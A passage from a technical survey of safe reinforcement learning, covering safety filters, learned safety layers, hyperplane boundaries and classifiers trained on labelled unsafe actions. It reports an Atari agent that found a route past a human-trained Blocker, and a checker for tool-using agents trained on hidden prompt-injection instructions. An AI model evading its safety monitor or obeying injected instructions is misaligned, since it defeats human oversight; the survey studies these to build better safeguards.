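| Filtered, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 12.6 ms |

The best filtered version beat the best ordinary one by 3.8 points, which is small next to a standard deviation of about 14. The difference in violations during training is far larger. (They did not fall to zero because the researchers had softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution.)

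Whether filtering saves time depends on the simulator. The fastest-learning ordinary version needed 1.8 times as many steps to reach a return of 200 as the fastest-learning filtered one, but each filtered step took five times as long. In a more detailed simulator that included the drone's own software, ordinary steps were only 13% faster than filtered ones. Agents from that simulator then flew a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. Filtered training with α = 1 scored 316.1, compared with 263.5 for ordinary training and 311.7 for ordinary training with a penalty of 1 per violation.

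The "filter off" column shows how dependent on the filter an agent can become. With α = 1 or less, the return collapsed when the researchers removed the filter. An agent that has learned to propose (2, 2) does well as long as the filter changes it to (1, 1), and the small penalty gave these agents little reason to stop proposing such actions. With α = 10, the average return did not collapse, but every version still broke the limits without the filter. A high return with the filter off is therefore not evidence that the agent no longer needs it.

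### How the interventions compare

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on their pendulum and drone tasks with five learning algorithms. Replacement did best on average, even though it is the simplest to build. Adding a penalty for triggering the filter improved results further. *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) also found that a straightforward baseline worked surprisingly well across several robots and types of constraint.

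Replacement did much worse on a harder drone task in Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*. Once a fixed fallback takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the proposal at all, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next intervention. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two:

executed action = (1 − λ) × proposal + λ × fallback.

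The weight λ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the edge of its safe region. On the drone task, AutoSafe had an average return of 740.8 and no violations. Replacement had an average return of 17.5 and 50 violations, and a projection filter had an average return of 132.4 and 877 violations.

AutoSafe's advantage is less clear on the other tasks. Replacement scored slightly higher than AutoSafe at regulating blood sugar, also without violations. On a four-legged robot, replacement averaged 1,880 and AutoSafe 2,015, but this difference is smaller than their standard deviations of 462 and 758.

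A further experiment suggests that replacing the agent's action may keep the system safe but prevent the agent from learning when the fallback controller works against the task. The fallback always steered a cart back to the middle of its track, while the agent's target was 0, 10 or 20 centimetres from the middle. When the target was the middle, the agent and the fallback worked together. With the other two targets, the rate of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps.

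### Must filtering lower the final reward?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that an agent trained behind a filter can eventually earn as much as the best safe policy. Apart from technical conditions, they assume that:

- the filter is perfect, meaning that it always returns a safe action and never changes one that is already safe
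- every training episode starts in a state from which the system can avoid failure forever
- the environment, the rewards and the filter do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded
- the learning algorithm would converge on an ordinary problem of the same kind
- the same filter stays on after training.

An action counts as safe here if the system is certain to land in a state from which it can still avoid failure forever.

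The main idea of the proof is that the filter leaves a policy unchanged if it takes only safe actions, and turns any other policy into a safe one. A safe policy therefore earns the same reward with or without the filter, and the best result with the filter equals the best result that any safe policy can achieve.

False alarms invalidate the first half of this argument. If the true limit is a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 but the filter enforces a stricter limit of a₁ + a₂ ≤ 0.8, the agent can never execute the safe action (0.5, 0.5), however long it trains. The theorem also does not rule out the vanishing gradients described above, because it concerns the reward at the optimum, and an agent stuck at (2, 2) has not reached the optimum. Oh and colleagues do not establish how quickly an agent learns with a filter.

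Perfect filters are also hard to build. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact calculation does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, and the simulated car in their experiments has more than 40 observation values. They used learned approximations and tested two ways of checking an action. One relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe, and it led to fewer violations than unfiltered training but did not eliminate them. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and accepted the action only if the car reached a safe stop. This version had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. With either check, the agents' returns were at least as high as those of unfiltered agents.

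## How is a measured safety signal predicted before the agent acts?

Many implicit constraints concern a quantity, such as a temperature or a distance, that a sensor can measure only after the agent has acted. With enough past measurements, a model can learn to predict the next reading, and a program can compare that prediction with the limit before the agent acts.

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a "safety layer" for systems such as data-centre cooling, robots and vehicles. The layer is meant to prevent all violations, even during training. Operators of such systems often have logs of past actions but cannot describe mathematically how the people or software chose them. Earlier methods for learning safely from logs needed that description to work out a new policy's long-term effects. The safety layer doesn't need it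 because it predicts only one step ahead.

### The linear model

Each log entry consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Write c̄(s) for the sensor reading in state s. The cost of an action is the reading that follows it, so c(s, a) = c̄(s′), and the model approximates this as

c(s, a) ≈ c̄(s) + g(s)·a.

Here g(s) is a list of sensitivities, one for each component of the action, and a neural network calculates it from the state. The sensitivities can differ from state to state in complicated ways, but within any one state, doubling the action doubles the predicted change. Training minimises the squared error, added up over the whole log:

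(c̄(s′) − c̄(s) − g(s)·a)².

Suppose an agent decides how much extra work to send to each of two server racks. The temperature is 0.8 and must not exceed 0.9, on a scale where 1 triggers an emergency shutdown. In this state the network outputs g = (0.1, 0.2), so work on the second rack produces twice as much heat per unit. The agent proposes (1, 1), and the model predicts a temperature of 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1.

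The layer then executes the nearest action that meets the predicted limit. For a single linear constraint, the projection formula from the previous section becomes

λ = (c̄(s) + g·a − ω) / (g·g)
executed action = a − λg,

with λ set to zero if it is negative. Here λ is (1.1 − 0.9) / (0.01 + 0.04) = 4, and the executed action is (1, 1) − 4 × (0.1, 0.2) = (0.6, 0.2). The predicted temperature is now 0.8 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.9, exactly at the limit.

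Stopping exactly at the limit leaves no room for error. If the second sensitivity is really 0.3, the corrected action heats the room to 0.92. Designers can allow for such errors by using a stricter limit in the formula. With a limit of 0.88, the executed action is (0.56, 0.12) and the true temperature is 0.892.

Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that takes the state and the action together, which lets it represent curved relationships too. This network corrected unsafe actions, but finding the nearest acceptable action required gradient descent, a step-by-step numerical search, for every action the agent proposed. The search was slow, and it became unstable when some components of the action affected the signal much more than others. It could also settle on an action that was better than its neighbours but not the best available, and every constraint needed a penalty weight tuned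 by hand. The linear model avoids this search and tuning, and its correction takes three lines of code.

### No violations in four simulations

In two of the four simulated tasks, the agent set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target without leaving an interval (Ball-1D) or a cube (Ball-3D). In the other two, it controlled the thrust of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The safety signals were the distances to the walls. For each task, the researchers trained the linear model on 1,000 episodes of random actions, and ten hidden neurons were enough. They set the limits slightly inside the real walls, by 0.1 for the balls and 0.05 for the spaceship, whose corridor was 1 wide.

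They then trained agents with DDPG, a standard off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, and ran a test episode after each training episode. In ten runs with different random seeds, no test episode with the safety layer ended in a violation on any task.

The alternative was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent came near a wall. The researchers tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23. At every width, a significant share of test episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task. Without the layer, the spaceship never learned to reach its target, because it earned a reward only on arrival and each crash sent it back to the start.

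The count of zero violations excludes the 1,000 random episodes used to collect data, each of which ended if the agent crossed a limit. Dalal and colleagues compare this cutoff to a real plant where a cautious backup controller takes over well below the dangerous temperature. Without such a backup, collecting the data may be the most dangerous part of the method.

They also tried collecting data by repeating one random action throughout each episode instead of drawing a new one at every step. This lowered the model's regression error but made the safety layer perform worse, which they attribute to differences in how exploratory the data are.

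For example, suppose the signal depends only on the first component of the action, with sensitivities g = (0.1, 0). In an episode that repeats the action (1, 1), the signal rises by 0.1 at each step. The sensitivities (0, 0.1) also predict this rise perfectly, but a layer that uses them will reduce the wrong component. If the log also contains the action (1, −1) in the same state, the two candidates predict 0.1 and −0.1, and only the first matches the data. A low average error is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the log contains varied actions in similar states.

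### When two limits apply at once

The formula assumes that at most one constraint is active, or needs a correction, at a time. Dalal and colleagues considered this reasonable for an agent among obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is nearest.

The assumption fails at a corner, where two limits bind at once. Suppose two signals are both at their limit of 0, with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), and the agent proposes (1, 1). Each constraint gives a multiplier of 1. The formula applies only one correction, so the executed action is either (0, 1), which raises the second signal to 1, or (1, 0), which raises the first to 1. The nearest action that respects both limits is (0, 0).

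Corners caused no trouble in the 2018 simulations. For systems where they might, Dalal and colleagues suggested merging the signals, for instance by modelling only the distance to the nearer wall. In a rough test on the simplest task, this worked about as well as separate models. But a merged signal is no longer linear in the action. In the corner example, the merged signal is the larger of the two, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) raise it by 1. A linear model that fits those two actions has sensitivities (1, 1), so it predicts no change for (1, −1), although that action also raises the merged signal by 1.

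Another solution is to try every combination of active constraints. Dalal and colleagues mentioned this method but did not use it. *CALOS* (2026) applies it to a quadrotor drone whose controller sets three torques under five linear constraints. With three torques, at most three independent constraints can be active at once, so there are 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 combinations of zero to three constraints. The program calculates the corrected action for each combination, discards any that break a constraint and keeps the one closest to the proposed action. It can do this in parallel for thousands of simulated drones.

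Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, met both difficulties when they extended the safety layer to three agents moving in a plane. If two agents are about to collide, each is an obstacle to the other, so constraints become active in pairs. The researchers used a general solver and let it exceed a limit, at a heavy penalty, when it could find no other solution. Under normal conditions there were no collisions in ten training runs of 8,000 episodes each, with or without this relaxation. The relaxation was meant for harder cases, in which the researchers disturbed the agents' movements or started them in unsafe positions. They report far fewer violations with it, but no guarantee of zero. (Their algorithm also adds exploratory noise after the correction,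 so the agents do not execute exactly the action that the layer approved.)

### Curves and momentum

A model that is linear in the action can miss a danger completely. Suppose the warehouse robot's jolt sensor reads 0.8, the limit is 0.9, and turning the wheel by a in either direction adds 0.2a². If the log contains as many left turns as right turns, the best-fitting sensitivity is zero. The model then predicts 0.8 for every turn and the layer never intervenes, although a full turn (a = 1 or −1) produces a jolt of 1.0.

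One remedy is to calculate the slope at the proposed action. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) keeps the closed-form correction but takes the slope from a learned critic of long-term costs. In the robot example, a model that had learned the curve would give a slope of 0.4 at a = 1. The condition becomes 1.0 + 0.4(a − 1) ≤ 0.9, so the layer reduces the turn to 0.75. The true jolt is then 0.9125, still slightly over the limit of 0.9 but much closer to it.

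Momentum causes a different error. When the action is zero, the 2018 model always predicts that the safety signal will stay the same. That suits the ball tasks, where a zero action means zero velocity, but a spaceship keeps moving with its engines off, so its signal can still change.

Suppose a wall is at position 1, the limit is 0.95, and the ship is at 0.93, drifting towards the wall by 0.04 per step. Full reverse thrust reduces the drift by 0.01 per step. The agent proposes no thrust. The model ignores drift and predicts 0.93, so the layer leaves the action unchanged and the ship moves to 0.97. Even if the layer then applies full reverse thrust, the ship reaches 1.00 on the next step and hits the wall. A model with an extra term for drift would have predicted 0.97, and the layer would have applied full reverse thrust one step earlier. The ship would have moved to 0.96, then 0.98, and stopped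 at 0.99. It would still have broken the limit, because looking one step ahead is not enough at that speed, but the margin between the limit and the wall would have prevented the crash.

Random thrusts tend to cancel out, so a ship that takes random actions mostly drifts slowly, and the missing term adds little to the regression error. A trained agent that heads straight for its target flies faster, so the error grows when it matters most. Dalal and colleagues restricted their claims to systems where an adjustment in one or a few steps can prevent a violation, and relied on the margins to compensate for inertia.

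### Later tests

Seven years later, Brahmanage and colleagues tested the learned linear model on the same four tasks. They combined it with projection and a penalty for predicted violations, once with DDPG and once with SAC, a newer off-policy algorithm. They also used the linear model's predictions to train their flow network, which maps the agent's outputs to allowed actions. The table shows the share of training episodes that ended in a violation, averaged over ten seeds.

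| Task | Projection, DDPG | Projection, SAC | Flow, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ball-3D | 16.0% | 23.2% | 0.4% |
| Spaceship, corridor | 54.3% | 23.7% | 12.1% |
| Spaceship, arena | 51.7% | 13.6% | 10.8% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the zero violations that Dalal and colleagues reported in 2018. The set-ups differed, and Dalal and colleagues counted violations in test episodes, while these figures come from training episodes, in which the agent also explores. But a layer that worked as intended would correct exploratory actions too. The results also varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points for DDPG in the corridor. At the least, the original result depended on details of the implementation. The flow did better with the same linear model, so the model's errors cannot explain all the violations under projection.

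The layer also did poorly at simulated driving. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests it on a car with a speed limit of 1.5 metres per second. The violation rate was 0.33 with the layer, nearly 1 for an agent without constraints, and 0.02 for the best method tested, which penalises predicted long-term costs. In a more realistic simulator with dense traffic, the layer's rate was 0.04 and the best method's was 0.01. Zhang and colleagues blame the layer's one-step horizon and the errors in its linear approximation.

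Their version was harder to get right than the original, though, because they trained the linear model alongside the agent instead of beforehand and used a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A speedometer reading of 1.4 shows that the car is close to the limit, but the cost is 0 both at 1.4 and at a standstill, so the model has little to learn from until the car is already speeding. The poor result is therefore weaker evidence against predicting a measured signal than it first appears.

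### Learning the boundary directly

A layer doesn't need to predict the signal if it can learn which actions to allow. Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, trained a network to output a boundary of the form

w(s)·a ≥ b(s).

The boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line if the action has two components and a plane if it has three. The filter passes actions on one side and moves the others to the nearest point on the boundary. The 2018 layer has the same form, apart from the direction of the inequality, but its offset is always the limit minus the current reading. Here the network also learns the offset b(s), so it can allow for drift.

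To train the filter, the researchers sampled states and actions, held each action for a short look-ahead time, and recorded whether the system was still in a set of states where it could remain safe indefinitely. For a pendulum, they used 10,000 states with 300 actions each and penalized a missed violation ten times as heavily as a false alarm. After training, they tightened the boundary slightly to allow for prediction errors. A longer look-ahead made a simulated car turn away from a forbidden area earlier, but too long a look-ahead made the filter overcautious.

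In the cart-and-pole environment Cart-Pole, this filter prevented all violations while agents learned three tasks, and it needed no retraining between them. However, it requires a known safe set, which the researchers had to design by hand. A second version needs no safe set. It learns the boundary by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each step without a violation. On Cart-Pole, it had far fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian, a common algorithm based on Lagrangian relaxation. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 16 state variables and six motors, it had about as many violations as PPO-Lagrangian. Lavanakul and colleagues observed a distribution shift there, in which the trained agent visited different states from those the filter had learned from.

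Linear boundaries also have a basis in control theory. In many mechanical systems, forces enter the equations of motion linearly, even when the rest of the equations are nonlinear. A control barrier function measures how far a state is inside the safe region. For these systems, it yields a linear constraint on the action that limits how fast this margin may shrink. Emam, Notomista and colleagues built a safety layer from such constraints in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). Gradients can pass through the layer, so the agent's learning accounts for the layer's corrections to its actions.

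### Models that carry uncertainty

A single prediction doesn't show how reliable it is. Suppose an action has a predicted temperature of 0.87 and the limit is 0.9. If three models trained separately on the same data predict 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88, the action is probably safe. If they predict 0.70, 0.86 and 1.05, the average is still 0.87, but the training data probably included few similar situations.

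Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, combined such a group of models, an ensemble, with learned hyperplanes. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, first trains the ensemble on initial data to predict the system's next state. The filter then trains in the ensemble's simulation, where failures do no damage. It receives a point for each step in which the system is safe and the uncertainty is low, and a large penalty if either condition fails. A further penalty discourages boundaries that forbid more than necessary. Next, an agent trains with the filter in place and gathers new data in the real environment. The ensemble learns from these data, the region of low uncertainty grows, and the next filter can allow more.

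Dyna-SAuR also changes how the filter describes a boundary. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves a hyperplane unchanged, so the 2024 filters had many ways to express the same boundary, and they could also place it entirely outside the available actions. Eisele and colleagues use a single arrow u with a length between 0 and 1. Its direction gives w, which has length 1, and its length sets the offset:

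b = (2 × length − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of w).

If u = (0.3, 0.4), its length is 0.5, so w is (0.6, 0.8) and b is 0. When each component of the action ranges from −1 to 1, this boundary runs through the middle of the action space and forbids half the actions. A u of length 0.9 in the same direction gives b = 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, which leaves only a small corner around the action (1, 1). When the researchers went back to learning w and b directly on Cart-Pole, the method no longer produced a reliable filter that allowed high returns.

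The tests of Dyna-SAuR used a version of Cart-Pole where the cart had to reach a goal close to its limits, and Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six motors. Over ten seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any other method, including PPO-Lagrangian and the 2024 filter trained by reinforcement learning. On Cart-Pole it failed at most once per seed. Its returns were the highest of the safe methods on Cart-Pole and about equal to those of PPO-Lagrangian on Walker, though a similar method without safety measures had higher returns on both. The failure counts leave out the initial data, and the other methods received an equal number of uncounted practice steps to match.

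On Walker, performance stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method does not yet expand the well-understood region efficiently when the state has many variables. They also note that how safe the filter is in reality depends on how accurate the ensemble is where its uncertainty is low. Low uncertainty does not guarantee accuracy, because models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong prediction.

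## How is a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe actions?

A person can often tell that an action is unsafe even when no sensor measures how close it comes to a limit. A warehouse supervisor, for example, may recognise reckless driving without being able to define it. Engineers can collect state-action pairs, ask people to label each one as safe or unsafe, and train a network to predict the labels.

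Let the label y be 1 for an unsafe pair and 0 for a safe one, and let h(s, a) be the network's score. Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy*, averaged over all labelled pairs:

−y log h(s, a) − (1 − y) log(1 − h(s, a)).

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) uses this loss to train a classifier of unsafe pairs that also takes a description of the constraint as input. An unsafe pair adds 0.11 to the loss if its score is 0.9, 0.69 if its score is 0.5 and 4.61 if its score is 0.01, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. With enough representative data, the score approaches the probability that the pair is unsafe.

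### Rare violations and the threshold

Suppose 20 of 1,000 labelled pairs are unsafe. A network that gave every pair the same score of 0.02 would have an average loss of only 0.098, because the 980 safe pairs dominate the average. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss of each unsafe pair by a weight w. Here a weight of 980 / 20 = 49 makes the two classes count equally. Sampling each unsafe pair 49 times as often has the same effect.

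Weighting changes what the score means. If the true probability that a pair is unsafe is q, the ideal weighted score is

wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With a weight of 49, a pair with a 2% chance of being unsafe gets a score of 0.5, and a pair with a 10% chance gets 0.84. For a network that fits the data perfectly, rejecting weighted scores above 0.5 is the same as rejecting unweighted scores above 0.02. Real networks are trained on limited data, so the weights also affect which patterns they learn.

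If the scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold can be calculated from the losses caused by the two types of error. Let M be the loss from a missed violation, F the loss from a false alarm, and q the probability that the action is unsafe. Accepting the action has an expected loss of qM and rejecting it has an expected loss of (1 − q)F, so the checker should reject when q exceeds F / (F + M). If a broken crate is as bad as 99 needless stops, the threshold is 0.01.

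But a network's scores are often poor estimates of probability. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) instead set the threshold from a target miss rate. They collected 25 unsafe states by simulating quadrotor drone flights and stopping each one when it became unsafe. Their checker judges states rather than state-action pairs, by comparing a state's distance to the nearest known unsafe state with its distance to the nearest known safe one.

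With 25 unsafe states, *conformal prediction* sets the threshold by scoring each one against the other 24 and ranking the results from most to least suspicious. A new unsafe state from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the 26 places in this ranking, so a threshold at the 21st place catches it with a probability of at least 21/26, or about 81%. The lowest miss rate that the method can guarantee with 25 unsafe examples is 1/26, or about 3.8%, however many safe examples there are.

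Feldman and colleagues also trained random forests, support vector machines and neural networks on the same data, each with and without class weights. Only the weighted random forest did about as well as their method.

### A human overseer and the Blocker

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, trained a classifier to take over from a human who was watching an agent learn. They used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe. In *Pong*, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In *Space Invaders*, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In *Road Runner*, where a coyote chases a bird, the bird must not die on the first level. The agent can avoid all three catastrophes by changing its action at the last moment, so the overseer needs no skill at the game.

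For the first 4.5 hours, the game ran slowly while one of the researchers watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The program stored each state-action pair and whether the researcher had blocked it. A convolutional network (a type suited to images), called the Blocker, then learned to predict the researcher's decision from the screen and the proposed action. For *Space Invaders* and *Road Runner*, the researchers weighted the blocked and unblocked classes equally. They started with a very low threshold for blocking, accepting many false alarms, and raised it until the agent could learn the game.

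The Blocker then checked the agent's actions for 12 to 24 hours at full speed. In *Pong*, it replaced rejected actions with "up". In *Space Invaders*, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In *Road Runner*, the agent had to choose again.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents overseen by the human and then by the Blocker caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still played well. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers connected it to other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

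Agents that lost points for catastrophes but were not blocked kept causing them at a low rate. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a trained *Pong* agent still attempted a catastrophe behind the Blocker, and found about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes. They then made the agent always take its preferred action. The attempts stopped if its learning was also turned off, but rose to 79 per 1,000 if it kept learning. The likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. An agent that has stopped meeting catastrophes gradually forgets to avoid them, so the Blocker has to stay on.

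*Road Runner* was harder because if the bird dies at the right moment, the agent repeats part of the first level and earns more points than it would on the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked different from the others on screen, and the Blocker presumably did not classify it as dangerous. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

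The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the network. The average death rate was 0.005 per frame without oversight, 0.002 before the corrections and 0.0001 after them. Even 0.0001 deaths per frame amounts to 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

Class weights make some labelling errors more damaging. With a weight of 49 on the unsafe class, a safe pair mislabelled as unsafe influences training as much as 49 correctly labelled safe pairs.

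### How much human time the labels take

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In *Pong*, the human spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, and training the Blocker required 120 catastrophes. The human therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

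Labelling was this quick only because the untrained agent kept attempting catastrophes, and it takes longer as the agent gets better at avoiding them. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid them so well that only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If it had avoided them that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of non-stop labelling.

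An agent can also avoid whole regions where the checker needs training examples. In *Space Invaders*, after the human had blocked shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting examples under those two would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

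A classifier that keeps learning alongside the agent has the same difficulty. Ardon, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one to recognise actions that have no effect, such as dropping an object the agent isn't holding. As the agent improves and the mask removes more of these actions, fewer examples of them enter the data. They therefore sampled each class in inverse proportion to its frequency and ignored the mask at random, so that the agent would still try some masked actions. Ignoring the mask wastes a few steps when the masked actions have no effect, but with unsafe actions it would deliberately cause violations, which is acceptable only in simulation.

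### Why action elimination uses the wrong bound for safety

Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018), in *Learn What Not to Learn*, also trained a network to remove actions, but with the opposite priority. Their agent played *Zork*, a text adventure in which the player types commands such as "open mailbox". Most commands make no sense in a given place, and the game returns messages such as "There are no trees to climb". They converted these messages into a signal of 1 for an invalid action and 0 for a valid one. They trained the network to predict this signal by minimising the squared error, and the agent chose among the actions the network had not removed.

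Removing a valid command could make the game impossible to finish, whereas trying an invalid one only wastes a turn. The method therefore removes an action only if

estimate − radius > ℓ,

where the estimate is the predicted signal, the radius measures its uncertainty, and ℓ is the threshold. The left-hand side is a lower confidence bound on how invalid the action is. If the expected signal is a linear function of the features that the network extracts, and the radius is wide enough, the rule never removes a valid action, with a probability of at least 1 − δ for a δ that the designer chooses.

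The radius shrinks as the agent tries the action in similar states. In the simplest case, where all states look the same, a common version of the estimate after n rejections in n attempts is n / (n + 1), and the radius is √(β / (n + 1)). Zahavy and colleagues set β to 0.5 and ℓ to 0.6. After six rejections, the lower bound is 0.857 − 0.267 = 0.590, which is below ℓ, so the action stays available. After the seventh, it is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625, which is above ℓ, so the method removes the action. Seven failed attempts do little harm in *Zork*, where each one wastes a turn, but they would do much more if each one broke a crate.

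A safety checker should add the radius instead of subtracting it, and block an action if it *might* be unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5 and a radius of 0.2, the two rules give these verdicts:

| Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Action elimination | Cautious checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | removes | blocks |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | keeps | blocks |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | keeps | blocks |
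| 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | keeps | allows |

Before there are any data, the estimate is 0 and the radius is 0.71, so elimination keeps every action while the cautious checker blocks them all. The cautious checker would then never gather evidence that anything is safe, so it needs some actions known to be safe or a person to query.

Elimination did help with *Zork*, where the maximum score is 350. With 131 commands taken from a guide to the game, the agent's best score in each run averaged 39 after a million steps, compared with 13.5 for an earlier system with about 150 commands. With 1,227 commands, it averaged 16, compared with 8.8 for another system with about 500. In a smaller quest with 215 commands, the agent did about as well as one given a list that the researchers had cut to 35 by hand.

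*I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Seurin, Preux and Pietquin, 2019) leaves every action available, which avoids the risk of removing a valid one. It assumes that the system already rejects dangerous commands, as a robot's controller does when a motor overheats. Each rejection provides a label without doing any damage. A classifier learns which actions are valid, and a second term in the agent's loss pushes the estimated value of rejected actions below that of the valid ones. Early mistakes by the classifier do less harm than they would if it removed actions. The agent learns to propose fewer forbidden actions, but safety still depends on the controller that rejects them.

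### Asking people about fewer pairs

*Active learning* reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which examples a person labels. *Learning What Can Be Picked* (2026) describes the usual loop for a classifier that predicts whether a fruit-picking robot can reach a fruit. The program trains on a few labelled examples, ranks the unlabelled ones by how useful their labels would be, gets labels for the highest-ranked ones, and trains again. It may choose the examples with scores closest to 0.5 or those on which several classifiers disagree most. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to state-action pairs. After each episode, the agent queries people only about the pairs it is least certain of.

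The measured reduction in labels can be small. In *TRACE* (2026), a classifier trained to identify the causes of failures in systems that combine humans, AI and automatic controllers did as well with 300 labels on uncertain cases as with 400 on random ones. That task is related to blocking unsafe actions but differs from it. The same 25% reduction would shorten the 110 days in the *Pong* example only to about 83.

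*General Hazard Detection* (2026) has people label only the weak or uncertain examples and uses the model's own predictions as labels for the rest. It gives those predictions less weight when they disagree with the labels of similar examples. *Careful Judge* (2026) has a cheap AI model label what it can and a person label the rest. It tries to minimise how often the person is asked while keeping the error below a set tolerance. If violations are rare and the tolerance applies to all wrong labels alike, a model that labels everything safe can meet it.

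Asking a person only about uncertain cases also fails to catch confident mistakes. If the *Road Runner* Blocker gave the top right-hand corner a score near zero, a program that asked only about cases scored near 0.5 would never have shown that corner to a person. Saunders and colleagues recognised this problem in 2017, when they proposed active learning to save labour. They wrote that for every new kind of catastrophe, the program must either block the action or make sure a human is watching, which requires some guarantee about what its queries can miss.

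Labelling whole runs instead of single steps also saves time. In a second experiment by Feldman and colleagues, one person watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses an even coarser label, recording only whether a run exceeded its cost budget. Every state gets its run's label, so 200 labels for runs of a thousand steps cover about 200,000 states. Many of these state labels are wrong because unsafe runs contain many harmless states. The method still works on the benchmarks tested because a few features of the state, such as speed, can be enough to separate safe runs from unsafe ones. If all runs looked alike until the last step, the labels would not show which step was dangerous.

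### Creating unsafe examples

If engineers can produce unsafe examples on purpose, they don't have to wait for the agent to encounter them by chance. If one in every four observations were a catastrophe, labelling the *Pong* data would take 0.8 seconds per observation × 4 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes = 384 seconds, or less than seven minutes.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a checker for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. Its generator writes a task in which one action is unsafe, such as obeying an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an e-mail, and simulates the task up to and beyond that action. It then goes back to the moment just before the action and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. Because the safe and unsafe versions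 share the same history, the checker has to judge the action itself. The generator also writes harmless tasks that use the same tools, so that the checker does not learn to reject a tool whenever it appears. On a test with harmful requests, adding these harmless tasks raised the F1 score from 69.2 to 75.2. F1 combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the checker on types of risk absent from its training data. After training on two types, it correctly classified 74.9% of cases involving six other types, compared with 49.6% before training and 76.8% after training on all eight. The generator's tools and types of risk come from the same benchmark as the test cases, so real incidents may differ more from the training data than these cases did.

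Experiments with class weights in one study show that the rarer class is not always the one that needs more weight. After training on labelled examples, the checker rejected too many safe actions, so the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning and compared several ways of giving safe examples more weight.

| Training | Safe actions accepted | Unsafe actions caught |
|---|---|---|
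| Labelled examples only | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.3% | 88.3% |
| 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| Fixed weights, 1.5 safe and 0.5 unsafe | 85.4% | 77.5% |
| Adaptive weights | 78.4% | 86.4% |

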